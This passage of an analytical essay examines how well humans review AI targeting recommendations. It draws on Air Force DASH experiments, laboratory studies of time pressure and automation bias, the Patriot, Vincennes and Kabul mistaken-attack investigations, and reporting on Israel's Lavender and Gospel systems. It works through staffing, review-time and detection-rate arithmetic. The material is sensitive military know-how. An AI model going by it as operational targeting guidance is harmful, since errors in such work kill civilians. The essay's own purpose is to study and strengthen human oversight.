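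Robert Claude, a Space Force major general on the team that runs the series, was more guarded. He told reporters that the software had written ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff wrote three in 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that he also said some of the software's plans would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a plan that might rely on a weapon with an infrared sensor when the sky is cloudy. A reviewer would need to know both the weapon and the forecast to notice the problem.

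If checking a plan took two minutes, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three of their own. But a reviewer could stop at the first valid plan. In one case in this experiment, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid. At that rate, a reviewer checking plans one by one would need about three minutes on average to reach a valid one. This would save time if reviewers can tell valid plans from invalid ones, but the published results do not show whether they can.

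In the third DASH, in September 2025, American, British and Canadian staff had to plan air strikes, move aircraft from a damaged base and protect a drifting navy ship, among other tasks. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, of which 48 per cent were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best program's plans were valid.

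Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team, listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The 97 per cent figure came from one of six companies' tools, and its developers had reformatted all the briefing material so that the program could process it. The organisers deliberately gave the staff unfamiliar problems and put them under stress, with an hour to solve them. Most knew only air operations, and one junior airman had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified imitations of the networks and data they were used to. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and writing plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model.

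The simulation also could not fully include the weather, so people added closed airfields and delays by hand. Claude's example of a subtle error in the previous experiment involved weather. The programs in the third experiment may therefore have had an easier test than they would face in a war.

The 48 per cent figure is discouraging for human review as well as for human planning. An airman who knows nothing about jammers will struggle both to plan with them and to notice that a program has used one wrongly. Checking a plan may still be easier than writing one, and the experiment could have tested this by giving the same staff the software's plans to judge. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the software's output "about 80% solutions" and said that it increased her trust, but the relevant question for human control is whether she could find the missing 20 per cent.

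In May 2026 the Air Force linked three programs, one to propose actions, one to pick weapons for them and one to write the full plan. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and now completed five or six in that time. That is about ten minutes each. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that decisions were significantly faster but the data analysis was still under way.

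A chain of programs makes review harder. If each of three programs were right 90 per cent of the time and they erred independently, only 73 per cent of the results would be free of error. A person who sees only the final plan also has to work out which step went wrong. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes another DASH, in which the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. That change would be a good test of whether anyone notices a plan that has just become unlawful, but Henley gives no figures for speed or errors.

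The Air Force could measure how well human review works in these experiments with little extra work. In the third experiment, it already judged which plans were valid, so it had the ground truth that forces at war usually lack. It would only need to record which of the software's plans the staff accepted or rejected, and calculate the detection and false rejection rates.

### Where the 86 seconds come from

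*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. The figure of 86 seconds per decision in War on the Rocks comes from dividing the 86,400 seconds in a day by 1,000 targets, not from timing reviewers.

Each target would get 86 seconds only if one person reviewed all thousand without a break, starting when the war began. Ten people working in parallel would have more than 14 minutes for each. Staff may also have reviewed many of the opening day's targets before the war. But reviewers also have to look at the targets they reject. If they rejected half of the software's nominations, a thousand strikes would require two thousand reviews.

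The number of reviewers who have to be on duty at any moment is

posts = nominations per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60.

For 1,000 nominations spread evenly over 24 hours, this gives:

| Review time for each target | Posts on duty at all hours | People, in eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 86 seconds | 1 | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 4 | 12 |
| 10 minutes | 7 | 21 |
| 20 minutes | 14 | 42 |
| 72 minutes (the furniture workshop) | 50 | 150 |

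These are minimums, since reviewers need breaks and days off. Seven posts with ten-minute reviews would be busy 99 per cent of the time, so a queue would build up quickly. If nominations arrive at random and reviews vary in length around an average of ten minutes, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about three hours in the long run. An eighth post reduces the wait to about six minutes and a ninth to about two.

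Reviewers have more trouble keeping up when nominations arrive in bursts. Suppose half of the day's thousand nominations arrive within four hours, perhaps because new satellite images have come in. Seven reviewers can review 168 of the 500 in that time, and the last target in the queue then waits about eight hours. To keep up, the force would need 21 posts during the burst. A headquarters that plans its staff around the daily average will therefore be short of reviewers when its commander most wants quick decisions.

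Still, the 150 people in the last row are fewer than a tenth of the 2,000 in the Iraq cell. If software does let 20 people do the work of 2,000, a force can assign some of the people it frees to review. The force would have to train them and arrange their access to the evidence before a war.

Adding commanders is harder. The division of tasks for the workshop gives the commander ten minutes to approve the attack, so at a thousand targets a day, approvals alone would require seven commanders on duty at all hours. Spreading the approvals over more officers probably means letting more junior officers make some of them. It also means that nobody may see the total civilian harm from the whole list of targets.

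Extra reviewers also do little to shorten any single review. An analyst and a legal adviser can work on the same file at once, but the adviser can't finish weighing the harm to civilians before knowing whether the building is a workshop or a barracks. Hiring more people therefore helps much more when a headquarters has too many targets to review than when one target is about to drive away.

### What haste does to a reviewer

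Rieger and Manzey (2020) report two laboratory experiments in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Some worked alone, some had advice from a highly reliable program, and some had advice from an unreliable one. In the first experiment, the advice came before participants inspected the image, and the shorter limit made results worse with or without a program. In the second, the advice came after they inspected the image, and the shorter limit made results worse only for those working alone.

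Rieger and Manzey found that time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, though it might be expected to help when a program is very good, because people have no time to second-guess it. In most conditions, people and program together did worse than the program alone.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) used a slower task. Participants worked through a set of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. One group saw the recommendation at the start, and another had to answer before seeing it. The timer counted down from 60 seconds and turned red, but participants could keep working after it ran out.

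The first experiment had 159 participants, who alternated between shifts with and without the timer. Those who saw the AI's advice before answering repeated its wrong or second-best answer 51 per cent of the time without the timer and 56 per cent with it, a difference small enough to be chance. For those who answered before seeing the advice, the rates were 37 and 42 per cent. People who had worked with the timer kept hurrying in later shifts without it.

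Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 316 people, who each worked either entirely with the timer or entirely without it. This time, people who saw the advice first followed bad recommendations significantly more often under time pressure. They were also faster than people who had to answer before seeing the advice, and about as accurate overall.

The most useful detail for a targeting cell is that people in the first experiment who answered before seeing the advice took 17 seconds longer per case, with or without the timer, and repeated the AI's bad answers 14 percentage points less often. Yet they were hardly more accurate overall, so they may also have relied less on the AI when it was right. A force that fears mistaken attacks more than missed targets might consider the extra time worthwhile, even if it runs to minutes with a real target file.

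Even with no timer, people who saw the AI's advice first accepted about half of its wrong or second-best answers. If the habit of hurrying continues after the time pressure ends in real work too, a unit that has rushed through the first week of a war may not slow down when the pace drops.

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System* examines strike planning, a task closer to the military one. Participants matched missiles to missions, and the deadlines changed towards the end. The paper reports that they used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, without a clear change in how they solved the problem.

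All of these experiments used invented tasks, and the first two allowed seconds or about a minute for a decision. They support giving reviewers more time and asking for their judgement before they see the machine's. A headquarters can't use them to work out whether identifying a building takes five minutes or twenty. To find that out, it would have to replay past cases under different time limits.

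### Three reasons for being in a hurry

Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A government's options for addressing this depend on where the time pressure comes from.

Sometimes the enemy determines how much time there is for review. If a missile is heading for a ship, the crew doesn't have ten minutes to review a decision, whatever the regulations require, so people have to set the limits for the ship's defences beforehand.

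In other cases the target won't stay where it is. A mobile launcher may drive off, or the enemy commander in Summers's compound may leave before the force can find out who else is in the building. The force can sometimes gain time by keeping a drone overhead. Otherwise it has to attack hastily or lose the opportunity.

The third source of time pressure is the number of targets the force itself has decided to hit in a day. This is the only source that a government or a commander can remove by changing the plan, because a warehouse or a fixed radar will usually still be there in an hour.

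There are serious military reasons for a fast plan. A large opening strike can destroy missile launchers before they fire and hit headquarters before the staff leave. Spreading the same strikes over ten days would give the enemy time to hide weapons, possibly among civilians, and to kill people on the attacker's side. If a fast campaign ends the war sooner, it may save civilian lives, though nobody can know this in advance. The officers behind DASH argue that American forces have to decide faster than any adversary. Even Summers, who wants better oversight, treats matching an adversary's capabilities as a basic requirement.

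Faster software could also leave people more time to think. When a program cuts a task from 50 minutes to ten, the staff can use the other 40 to check the result or to do four more tasks. The battle manager in the May 2026 experiment described doing more tasks. A commander could order staff to use the time for checking instead, but has to do so explicitly, because the quality of a review is harder to measure than the number of targets.

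The three sources of pressure often occur together. A fixed headquarters may contain a general who is about to leave, and a force may choose a high tempo because the enemy is about to fire. For each target, staff could write down what the force would lose by waiting an hour. If they can't name anything, the hurry is the force's own choice and the target can wait for a full review.

### Ways to protect the time for review

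Software can easily enforce a minimum review time by locking the approval button until the time has passed. This removes the incentive to rush, but it doesn't ensure that reviewers read the file. The force should base the minimum on a test. If reviewers catch many more errors in ten minutes than in two, but hardly any more in twenty than in ten, ten minutes is a reasonable minimum for that kind of target.

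A cap on how many nominations each reviewer gets per hour keeps a long queue from rushing them. If a review takes ten minutes, a cap of five an hour leaves each person ten minutes an hour for rest or for a difficult case. A thousand nominations a day then take 25 eight-hour shifts instead of 21. Once every reviewer has reached the cap, the commander, who wants the higher tempo, has to find more reviewers or accept fewer strikes. The cap should count buildings, because staff could otherwise get around it by bundling several into one nomination. Somebody also has to check which nominations the program drops to stay under the cap, or the cap will make the triage trap worse.

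Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes about 167 hours. If the targets are sorted by risk, the same time allows 30 minutes for each of the 200 most dangerous and five minutes for each of the other 800. This seems clearly better than treating an isolated radar and an apartment block alike, provided the sorting is right. A school that the database lists as a barracks would get only five minutes, and the mistakes that kill the most civilians may well be of this kind. Giving the 30-minute review to a random 5 per cent of the low-risk targets would show how often the sorting fails, and would take about 17 more hours, less than one extra post. Most of the wrongly sorted buildings would still get only the five-minute review.

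A commander can also approve a whole class of targets beforehand. This works for incoming rockets because a sensor can measure their speed and path, which define the class, and civilian objects seldom resemble them. It works poorly for "militia headquarters" because the doubt is about whether a particular building is one. Approving all drone workshops in advance would save the commander's ten minutes on the furniture workshop, but identifying it, arguing the case, assessing the harm to its neighbours and watching the attack would still take the other 62 minutes. A force that skipped those steps too would be close to using an autonomous weapon.

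Summers's "live red team", a second program that generates arguments against the first one's recommendations, might save time if it directs reviewers to the right files. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, suppose the second program flags 80 of the wrong ones and 180 of the correct ones. Reviewers could spend 30 minutes on each of these 260 files and five minutes on each of the rest. That takes about 192 hours, or eight posts staffed around the clock. Nearly a third of the files in the long review would contain an error, so reviewers would be less likely to stop paying attention than if they found one in every hundred. The remaining 740 files would still contain 20 errors.

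These numbers are invented, but the Air Force could measure the real ones in its simulated battles, as long as crews with and without the second program get the same time for each plan.

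## What investigations of mistaken attacks found

Accident investigators study crews who had live missiles and believed that somebody was about to attack, whereas nobody died when a reviewer made a mistake in the laboratory experiments or the Air Force's simulated battles. Investigators also start work knowing what the target really was, which a force at war usually doesn't know, because the attack has already been found to have hit a friendly jet, an airliner or a family.

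The mistake arose differently in three well-documented cases. In 2003 an American missile crew in Kuwait accepted a computer's wrong classification. In 1988 the crew of an American warship acted on false reports even though their own system held correct data. In 2021 people watched a man in Kabul for hours and misjudged him, though no program had proposed him as a target.

### Patriot: one symbol and one minute

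On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Army Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the second Tornado began its descent, the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it as heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code. They got no reply and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

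The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. The computer tracked and classified objects, and the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. In terms of levels of automation, the crew could accept or refuse a single suggestion. They had very little to check it against. The symbol on the screen was the computer's own conclusion. The computer had also already used the missing IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying the track as a missile, so the missing reply was not a separate piece of evidence.

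The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado.

Most of the eight contributory factors the board listed were in place before the jet appeared on the screen. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were so broad that an ordinary descent met them. The board wanted criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery's equipment did not have them loaded. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system,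 with little practice in recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

This barely fits the strict definition of automation bias, because the crew had almost no contrary evidence to ignore. They also followed their rules of engagement. A more sceptical crew could have held fire, but the missile might have hit them if the symbol had been right.

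On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). Much less is public about this case than about the Tornado. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined both losses. The wording of its unclassified summary suggests that the F/A-18 was mistaken for a ballistic missile, but the summary does not describe what the Patriot crew saw or how long they had to decide. The case therefore shows that the Tornado loss was not a freak accident, but provides little evidence of how the human check failed.

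The Board's main criticism was that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack and was a poor match for this war. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two friendly aircraft lost were a small share of those sorties, about one in 20,000, but they accounted for two of the eleven Patriot engagements, or 18 per cent. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very accurate classifier can produce many false alarms relative to real threats. The Board recommended more operator oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles did any damage.

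Testers could have exposed the fault beforehand by feeding the software recordings of friendly jets descending to land with their IFF switched off. If the missile symbol appeared, they could have shown the same tracks to crews, mixed with real missile profiles, and counted how often the crews held fire. If they had watched normal traffic instead of choosing cases, they would have needed about 60,000 flights for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one failure this rare.

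Part of the fault was already known. The Board reported that the encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many training exercises, and its members were puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix. Testing protects people only if someone is required to act on the results.

### Aegis: limits set before the fight

The US Navy's Aegis system, which links a ship's radar, computers and missiles, lets the crew set many of the rules beforehand. On the day the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, its software settings in effect divided tasks between the crew and the system. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) lists those settings.

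The system sent IFF challenges to tracked ships and aircraft once a minute. It labelled an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if it was at least 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots. It was set to alert the crew when an approaching aircraft was 45 to 55 miles away, and again at 15 to 30 miles. One close-range gun was in automatic mode with a hold on firing. Under the captain's standing orders, only he and his tactical action officer could release weapons.

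The "assumed enemy" setting was much narrower than the Patriot's missile criteria, and few airliners would ever meet it. But people on the Vincennes had to apply a broad rule. Orders for the region told crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran, airliners as well as fighters, "unknown, assumed enemy". After the inquiry, General George Crist, head of US Central Command, ordered a correction to this guidance. Setting limits in advance therefore helps only if somebody checks how many harmless things fall inside them.

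The investigators recorded that no target triggered the alerts during the engagement, although the airliner flew through both distance bands. A trial with a single friendly aircraft could have shown whether the alerts worked as the crew expected.

### Vincennes: correct data, wrong reports

On 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time. About seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected the airliner, two of its missiles hit the plane and killed all of the roughly 290 people on board.

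The first error was in identification. An operator set his IFF receiver to the distance of the airport and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. He picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground and reached the ship because of unusual atmospheric conditions. The operator announced an F-14. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge this.

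Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he let the aircraft come closer. Then a petty officer began reporting that it was descending. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed this on as fact, although the screen in front of him would have shown the aircraft climbing. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the threat, and his attention had been on the boats for most of that time.

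Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators compared what the crew remembered with the ship's data tapes, which recorded the aircraft's track second by second and many of the buttons the operators pressed.

| | What crew members reported or recalled | What the tapes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| IFF code | A military code linked to F-14s | Only the code that air traffic control had assigned to the flight |
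| Altitude | Falling, to between 7,000 and 8,000 feet at launch | Rising throughout, to almost 13,000 feet at launch |
| Speed near the end | About 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| Path | Veering towards the American ships | Inside its air corridor, about three nautical miles off the centre line |

One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when it was already falling. Without the tapes, investigators would have had several sincere witnesses to a dive that never happened. In the first official account, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had also told the public that the aircraft was diving, and that it was outside its normal corridor, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

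Aegis measured the aircraft's height, speed and course accurately and received the right code, but it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Iranian military aircraft also used codes of that type. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. The crew labelled the aircraft in the system, first as "assumed enemy" and then as "F-14".

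Senior officers disagreed about whether the correct data would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Crowe replied that the aircraft would still have counted as a possible enemy and that the false reports of a dive were unlikely to have been decisive. Crist thought the last of those reports might have been pivotal. Fogarty seems right to have said only that Rogers might have held fire, because some of what alarmed Rogers was true. The aircraft had come from an airfield with fighters, was flying towards his ship and did not answer repeated radio warnings.

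Human judgement still made the outcome worse, since people misidentified the aircraft and wrongly reported that it was diving, although the measurements were accurate. They did so because they trusted one another, not because they distrusted the computer. The air-threat adviser later said of the operators, "I had no reason to doubt them". In the aircraft-recognition experiments, too, even skilled participants remained willing to follow a well-tested human analyst. Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are convinced of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it.

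The ship's equipment was partly at fault, although Time reported when the first findings leaked that the blame had fallen on the men and not the machines. The large screens the captain and his advisers used could not show altitude in real time, so the officers had to check smaller displays. Crowe recommended considering a plain "ascending" or "descending" label on the large screen. A task division that gives a captain the final decision should also ensure that the captain can see such information at a glance.

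The crew of another American ship, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft from about 18 nautical miles away from the Vincennes. Their captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, and two of the crew thought it was a commercial flight. This was close to a natural experiment, but the comparison is not a fair one because the Sides was not fighting the boats and the airliner was not heading for it.

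An effectiveness test could have reproduced these conditions. The crew had practised against 17 attacking aircraft near the Philippines, but they had told friend from enemy mainly by encrypted IFF, which would not help with an airliner. Because the ship deployed early, it missed two further exercises for the Gulf. A better test would have had an airliner leave Bandar Abbas behind schedule during a boat attack, with one operator instructed to report a false descent. Testers could then have seen from the tapes whether anyone checked the altitude. After the inquiry, Crist proposed related battle simulations to measure how people perform under peak stress.

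Such a test would need to include many harmless aircraft. In the month before the disaster, American crews in the region issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial aircraft. A crew with that experience would learn to expect that the aircraft it challenged were military.

### Kabul: eight hours of watching

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a US drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). A strike cell in Qatar was assigned to disrupt terrorist plots against the evacuation. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that the cell wrongly identified Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker, as a potential threat and followed his car through the city. People made that identification themselves, using surveillance and other intelligence.

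The people responsible for the 2021 US drone strike in Kabul had far more time than the crews of the Patriot battery or the Vincennes. The Intercept (2021) reports that the errors arose over eight hours of aerial surveillance. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, interviewed 29 people and found no violation of law. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes his explanation: "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. If an analyst thinks a driver is a bomber, each ordinary stop the driver makes over eight hours can look like preparation for an attack.

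Communication between the people involved was also poor. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the teams operating the surveillance aircraft could give the strike cell additional context only through a secure chat. Said found that footage from two minutes before the launch showed evidence of a child at the compound. According to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, he acknowledged that he had studied the data for weeks, while the strike cell had hours. He also knew that children had died there, which makes a small shape on a screen much easier to recognise.

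The long surveillance therefore did little to protect anyone who appeared at the end of it. In the division of tasks for the furniture workshop, a person watches a live picture for at least two minutes before release. Judging by the Kabul attack, two minutes may be too short if the person who sees a child has to type a message to the person who can stop the attack.

Said recommended a procedure to counter confirmation bias, better information sharing and a better assessment of whether civilians are present. The procedure could be a "red team", someone in the strike cell whose job is to question its conclusions. In Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, he imagines this person pointing out that activity the cell considers "nefarious" could also be "very benign". Summers proposes giving a similar job to a program, which would challenge targeting recommendations.

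The recommendation to include a dissenter is sensible, but one failed strike cannot show that it works. A dissenter may see the same footage and believe the same warning as everyone else, or object so routinely that colleagues stop listening. A force could test the idea by warning several strike cells to expect a car bomb, then showing them a day's recorded surveillance of an ordinary driver. Half the cells would have a dissenter. The test would also need recordings of real attackers, to measure how often cells mistakenly reject them as targets.

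Testers could have found the communication problem more easily. They could have put a child in footage that only the surveillance team saw, then timed how long the strike cell took to stop the attack.

### The corrections that nobody investigates

Investigators usually have more evidence than outside researchers do. Fogarty's team had the tapes and formal testimony, and the British board had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements from both countries. Such material is strong evidence of how a particular check failed, and it reveals causes that an experiment with one person at a screen would miss, such as unloaded codes, a delayed shipment of radios or an adviser who doesn't look at his own display.

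Investigations of mistaken attacks are weak evidence of how often human checks fail, because they begin only after an attack has gone wrong. In the earlier example of 100 wrong recommendations, reviewers who caught 60 would leave 40 mistaken attacks to investigate, and reviewers who caught 95 would leave five. In both cases, every file would describe a reviewer who missed an error, so someone who read only the files could not tell the good reviewers from the mediocre ones.

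The Patriot figures have this gap even though the total number of flights is known. The Defense Science Board's summary does not give the number of times the software classified a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew held fire. If crews held fire 98 times and fired twice, they caught 98 per cent of the errors. If the software made only the two errors that ended in a shot, they caught none. FlightGlobal (2004) mentions an American F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar after the system had targeted it, a near miss that might never have become public if the pilot had not fired.

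The Gulf inquiry describes one of the missing cases. On 8 June 1988, less than a month before the Vincennes disaster, the frigate USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged an aircraft landing at Dubai. A British Airways flight answered, turned as instructed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft. Air traffic controllers protested and the American embassy apologised. An investigation of this incident, which harmed no one, would have shown how easily a warship's crew could misjudge civilian traffic.

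Conspicuous failures are also more likely to be investigated thoroughly. A strike on a school, like the one at Minab in Iran, attracts far more attention than a mistaken attack on an isolated farmhouse, so the accident record probably overrepresents some kinds of error. The investigators' place in the chain of command matters too. Central Command's first review of the Kabul strike reached largely the same conclusions as Said's, but the Secretary of Defense still ordered a second review from outside the strike planners' chain of command.

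Said repeatedly told reporters not to extrapolate from a "very unique" strike made under time pressure and high threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects that his own account raises profound questions about the methods behind the whole drone programme. Said is right that one case gives no failure rate, but other strike cells may share the fault if they interpret video in the same way and pass on warnings through the same kind of chat. Only an examination of their strikes could show how often it matters.

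Measuring a detection rate requires a random sample of rejected and approved targets. That sample would also correct much of this bias, provided the force kept its recordings whenever a crew held fire. A missile crew's decision not to fire is often easy to score, because the aircraft usually lands somewhere and is identified. When a reviewer spares a building, it may be years before anyone learns whether it was a military target.

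## What reporting from Gaza and Iran shows about human review

Fogarty's investigators had the data tapes of the Vincennes, but outsiders have no comparable records from the wars in Gaza and Iran, where Israeli and American forces used software to recommend targets on a large scale. Outsiders know about human review there mostly from officers and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously, and from the governments' replies.

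### Two programs in Gaza

The Israeli military uses a program called the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, to find places to bomb. It searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that seem to belong to an enemy force and recommends them to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine, the Israeli publication that first reported much of this, that the Gospel let the army run a "mass assassination factory". Another program, Lavender, marks people as possible targets.

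The military wanted more targets because its air force had run out of them in earlier wars in Gaza. Aviv Kohavi, its chief of staff until 2023, said that staff used to produce about 50 targets a year there. In the war of May 2021, the new targeting directorate produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. When targets ran low again in the war that began in October 2023, the military used the Gospel to produce hundreds of new ones, according to Ynetnews's account of a Washington Post investigation. The half left unattacked in 2021 is not a reliable override rate, because a target can also survive when no aircraft is free or the war ends first.

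The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank that studied the 2021 war, found that the Gospel program had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the military had discarded the intelligence that analysts had examined and judged harmless. A force that discards this intelligence loses examples that could teach the program to recognise an ordinary building, as well as the files it would need to check whether its reviewers rejected the right targets.

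### Twenty seconds for a name

Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which +972 published on 3 April, draws on the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers. The magazine also shared their accounts with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024). The officers said that the Lavender system at one point listed as many as 37,000 men it linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

Early in the war, officers had general approval to adopt these lists. They did not have to check why the program had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence, according to a summary in Longreads (2024). One officer usually spent about 20 seconds on each name, only to confirm that the target was male. The officer did dozens of these checks a day and claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Common Dreams quotes testimony from another source, identified as B., who spoke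 of "just a few seconds".

If this is accurate, the software identified and nominated the targets, and having a human confirm that each target was male was almost useless as a check on either step, because most men in Gaza did not belong to an armed group. That check could catch cases where a suspect had passed his phone to his wife, but not cases where the program had mistaken a police officer or a neighbour for a fighter.

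The officers described strong pressure for more targets, but longer checks would have been feasible. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Checking them for ten minutes each would take about 6,170 hours. A hundred people could do that in eight days, and the targeting directorate reportedly had hundreds of staff. One source who defended the practice gave a different reason for the short checks: a junior militant was not worth the manpower, so the army accepted the machine's margin of error.

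The military rejected this account and denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It said that what +972 called a list was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. An intelligence official said in the later Washington Post investigation, which NZ Herald carried, that an officer had to sign off on any recommendation. The military also told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made the process more accurate.

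### Who could know what

An officer who approved targets knows how long each approval took, but may not know what another unit did or whether someone checked the name again before the strike. The six people also chose to speak to a magazine critical of the war, so they are not a random sample of the intelligence corps. But they were describing their own part in approving strikes with hardly any checks, which people seldom invent.

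The military is better placed than anyone to know how long reviews took, since it can question its staff and search its systems. Its reply described what the directives required but left open whether officers under pressure complied. The military also disputed whether Lavender was a list or a database. That distinction matters less than it seems, because a database entry marking a man as a probable militant serves as a nomination if officers are free to act on it.

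Kahn and colleagues side with the military on the central point, judging in a footnote to their study of West Point cadets that the early reports of seconds-long decisions were "likely incorrect". They cite the Washington Post investigation. They think the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement. The footnote contains no new evidence on how long reviews took, and they describe the controversy as beyond the scope of their paper.

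Their explanation is also compatible with the testimony. A commander can set the program's confidence threshold for putting a name on the list, and an officer can then spend 20 seconds on each name. The sign-off the official described to the Post doesn't set a minimum review time either. Refuting the officers would require review times or a description of a later, more careful check.

According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the Post's reporting, Hamas operatives often said "watermelon" when they meant a bomb, and an internal audit found that the software could not handle such code words. An officer who checked the intercepted call might have understood it, but could not have done so from the program's conclusion alone.

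Sophia Goodfriend, writing in the London Review of Books, says her own sources confirmed that Lavender, the Gospel and a tracking tool called Where's Daddy were widely used. That is good evidence that the programs existed and mattered, but it doesn't establish how long people spent on each name. The figure of 20 seconds is credible for some officers in the first months of the war, though nobody has shown that it was normal across the whole force.

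The testimony differs from the findings of the *Black Box Warfare* experiments, in which Israeli military personnel tended to distrust a machine's recommendations, especially when many civilians might die. The officers' orders may explain the difference. Participants in the experiments were free to weigh each recommendation, but the officers in Abraham's article had approval to adopt the list without examining the basis for it.

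### What a ten per cent error rate describes

The officers also said the army approved wide use of Lavender after checking a sample of its names and finding about 90 per cent of them accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were not militants.

This figure is *p*, the share of recommendations that are wrong. It describes the program's output before human review, so it doesn't measure how many of the wrong names reviewers caught. Careful reviewers might have removed 3,000 of those 3,700 men from the list, while reviewers who confirmed only that each target was male might have removed almost none. The sampled error rate would be 10 per cent in both cases.

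An army that has such a sample is nevertheless close to being able to measure its reviewers. It would need a second random sample, drawn from the names they approved, and their override rate. If *q* is the share of approved names that are wrong and *r* is the override rate, the detection rate is

*d* = 1 − *q*(1 − *r*)/*p*.

The product *q*(1 − *r*) is the share of all recommendations that were wrong but approved. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, the formula gives the same 60 per cent as a direct count. If the error rate among approved names were also 10 per cent, *d* would equal *r*, as with random rejection.

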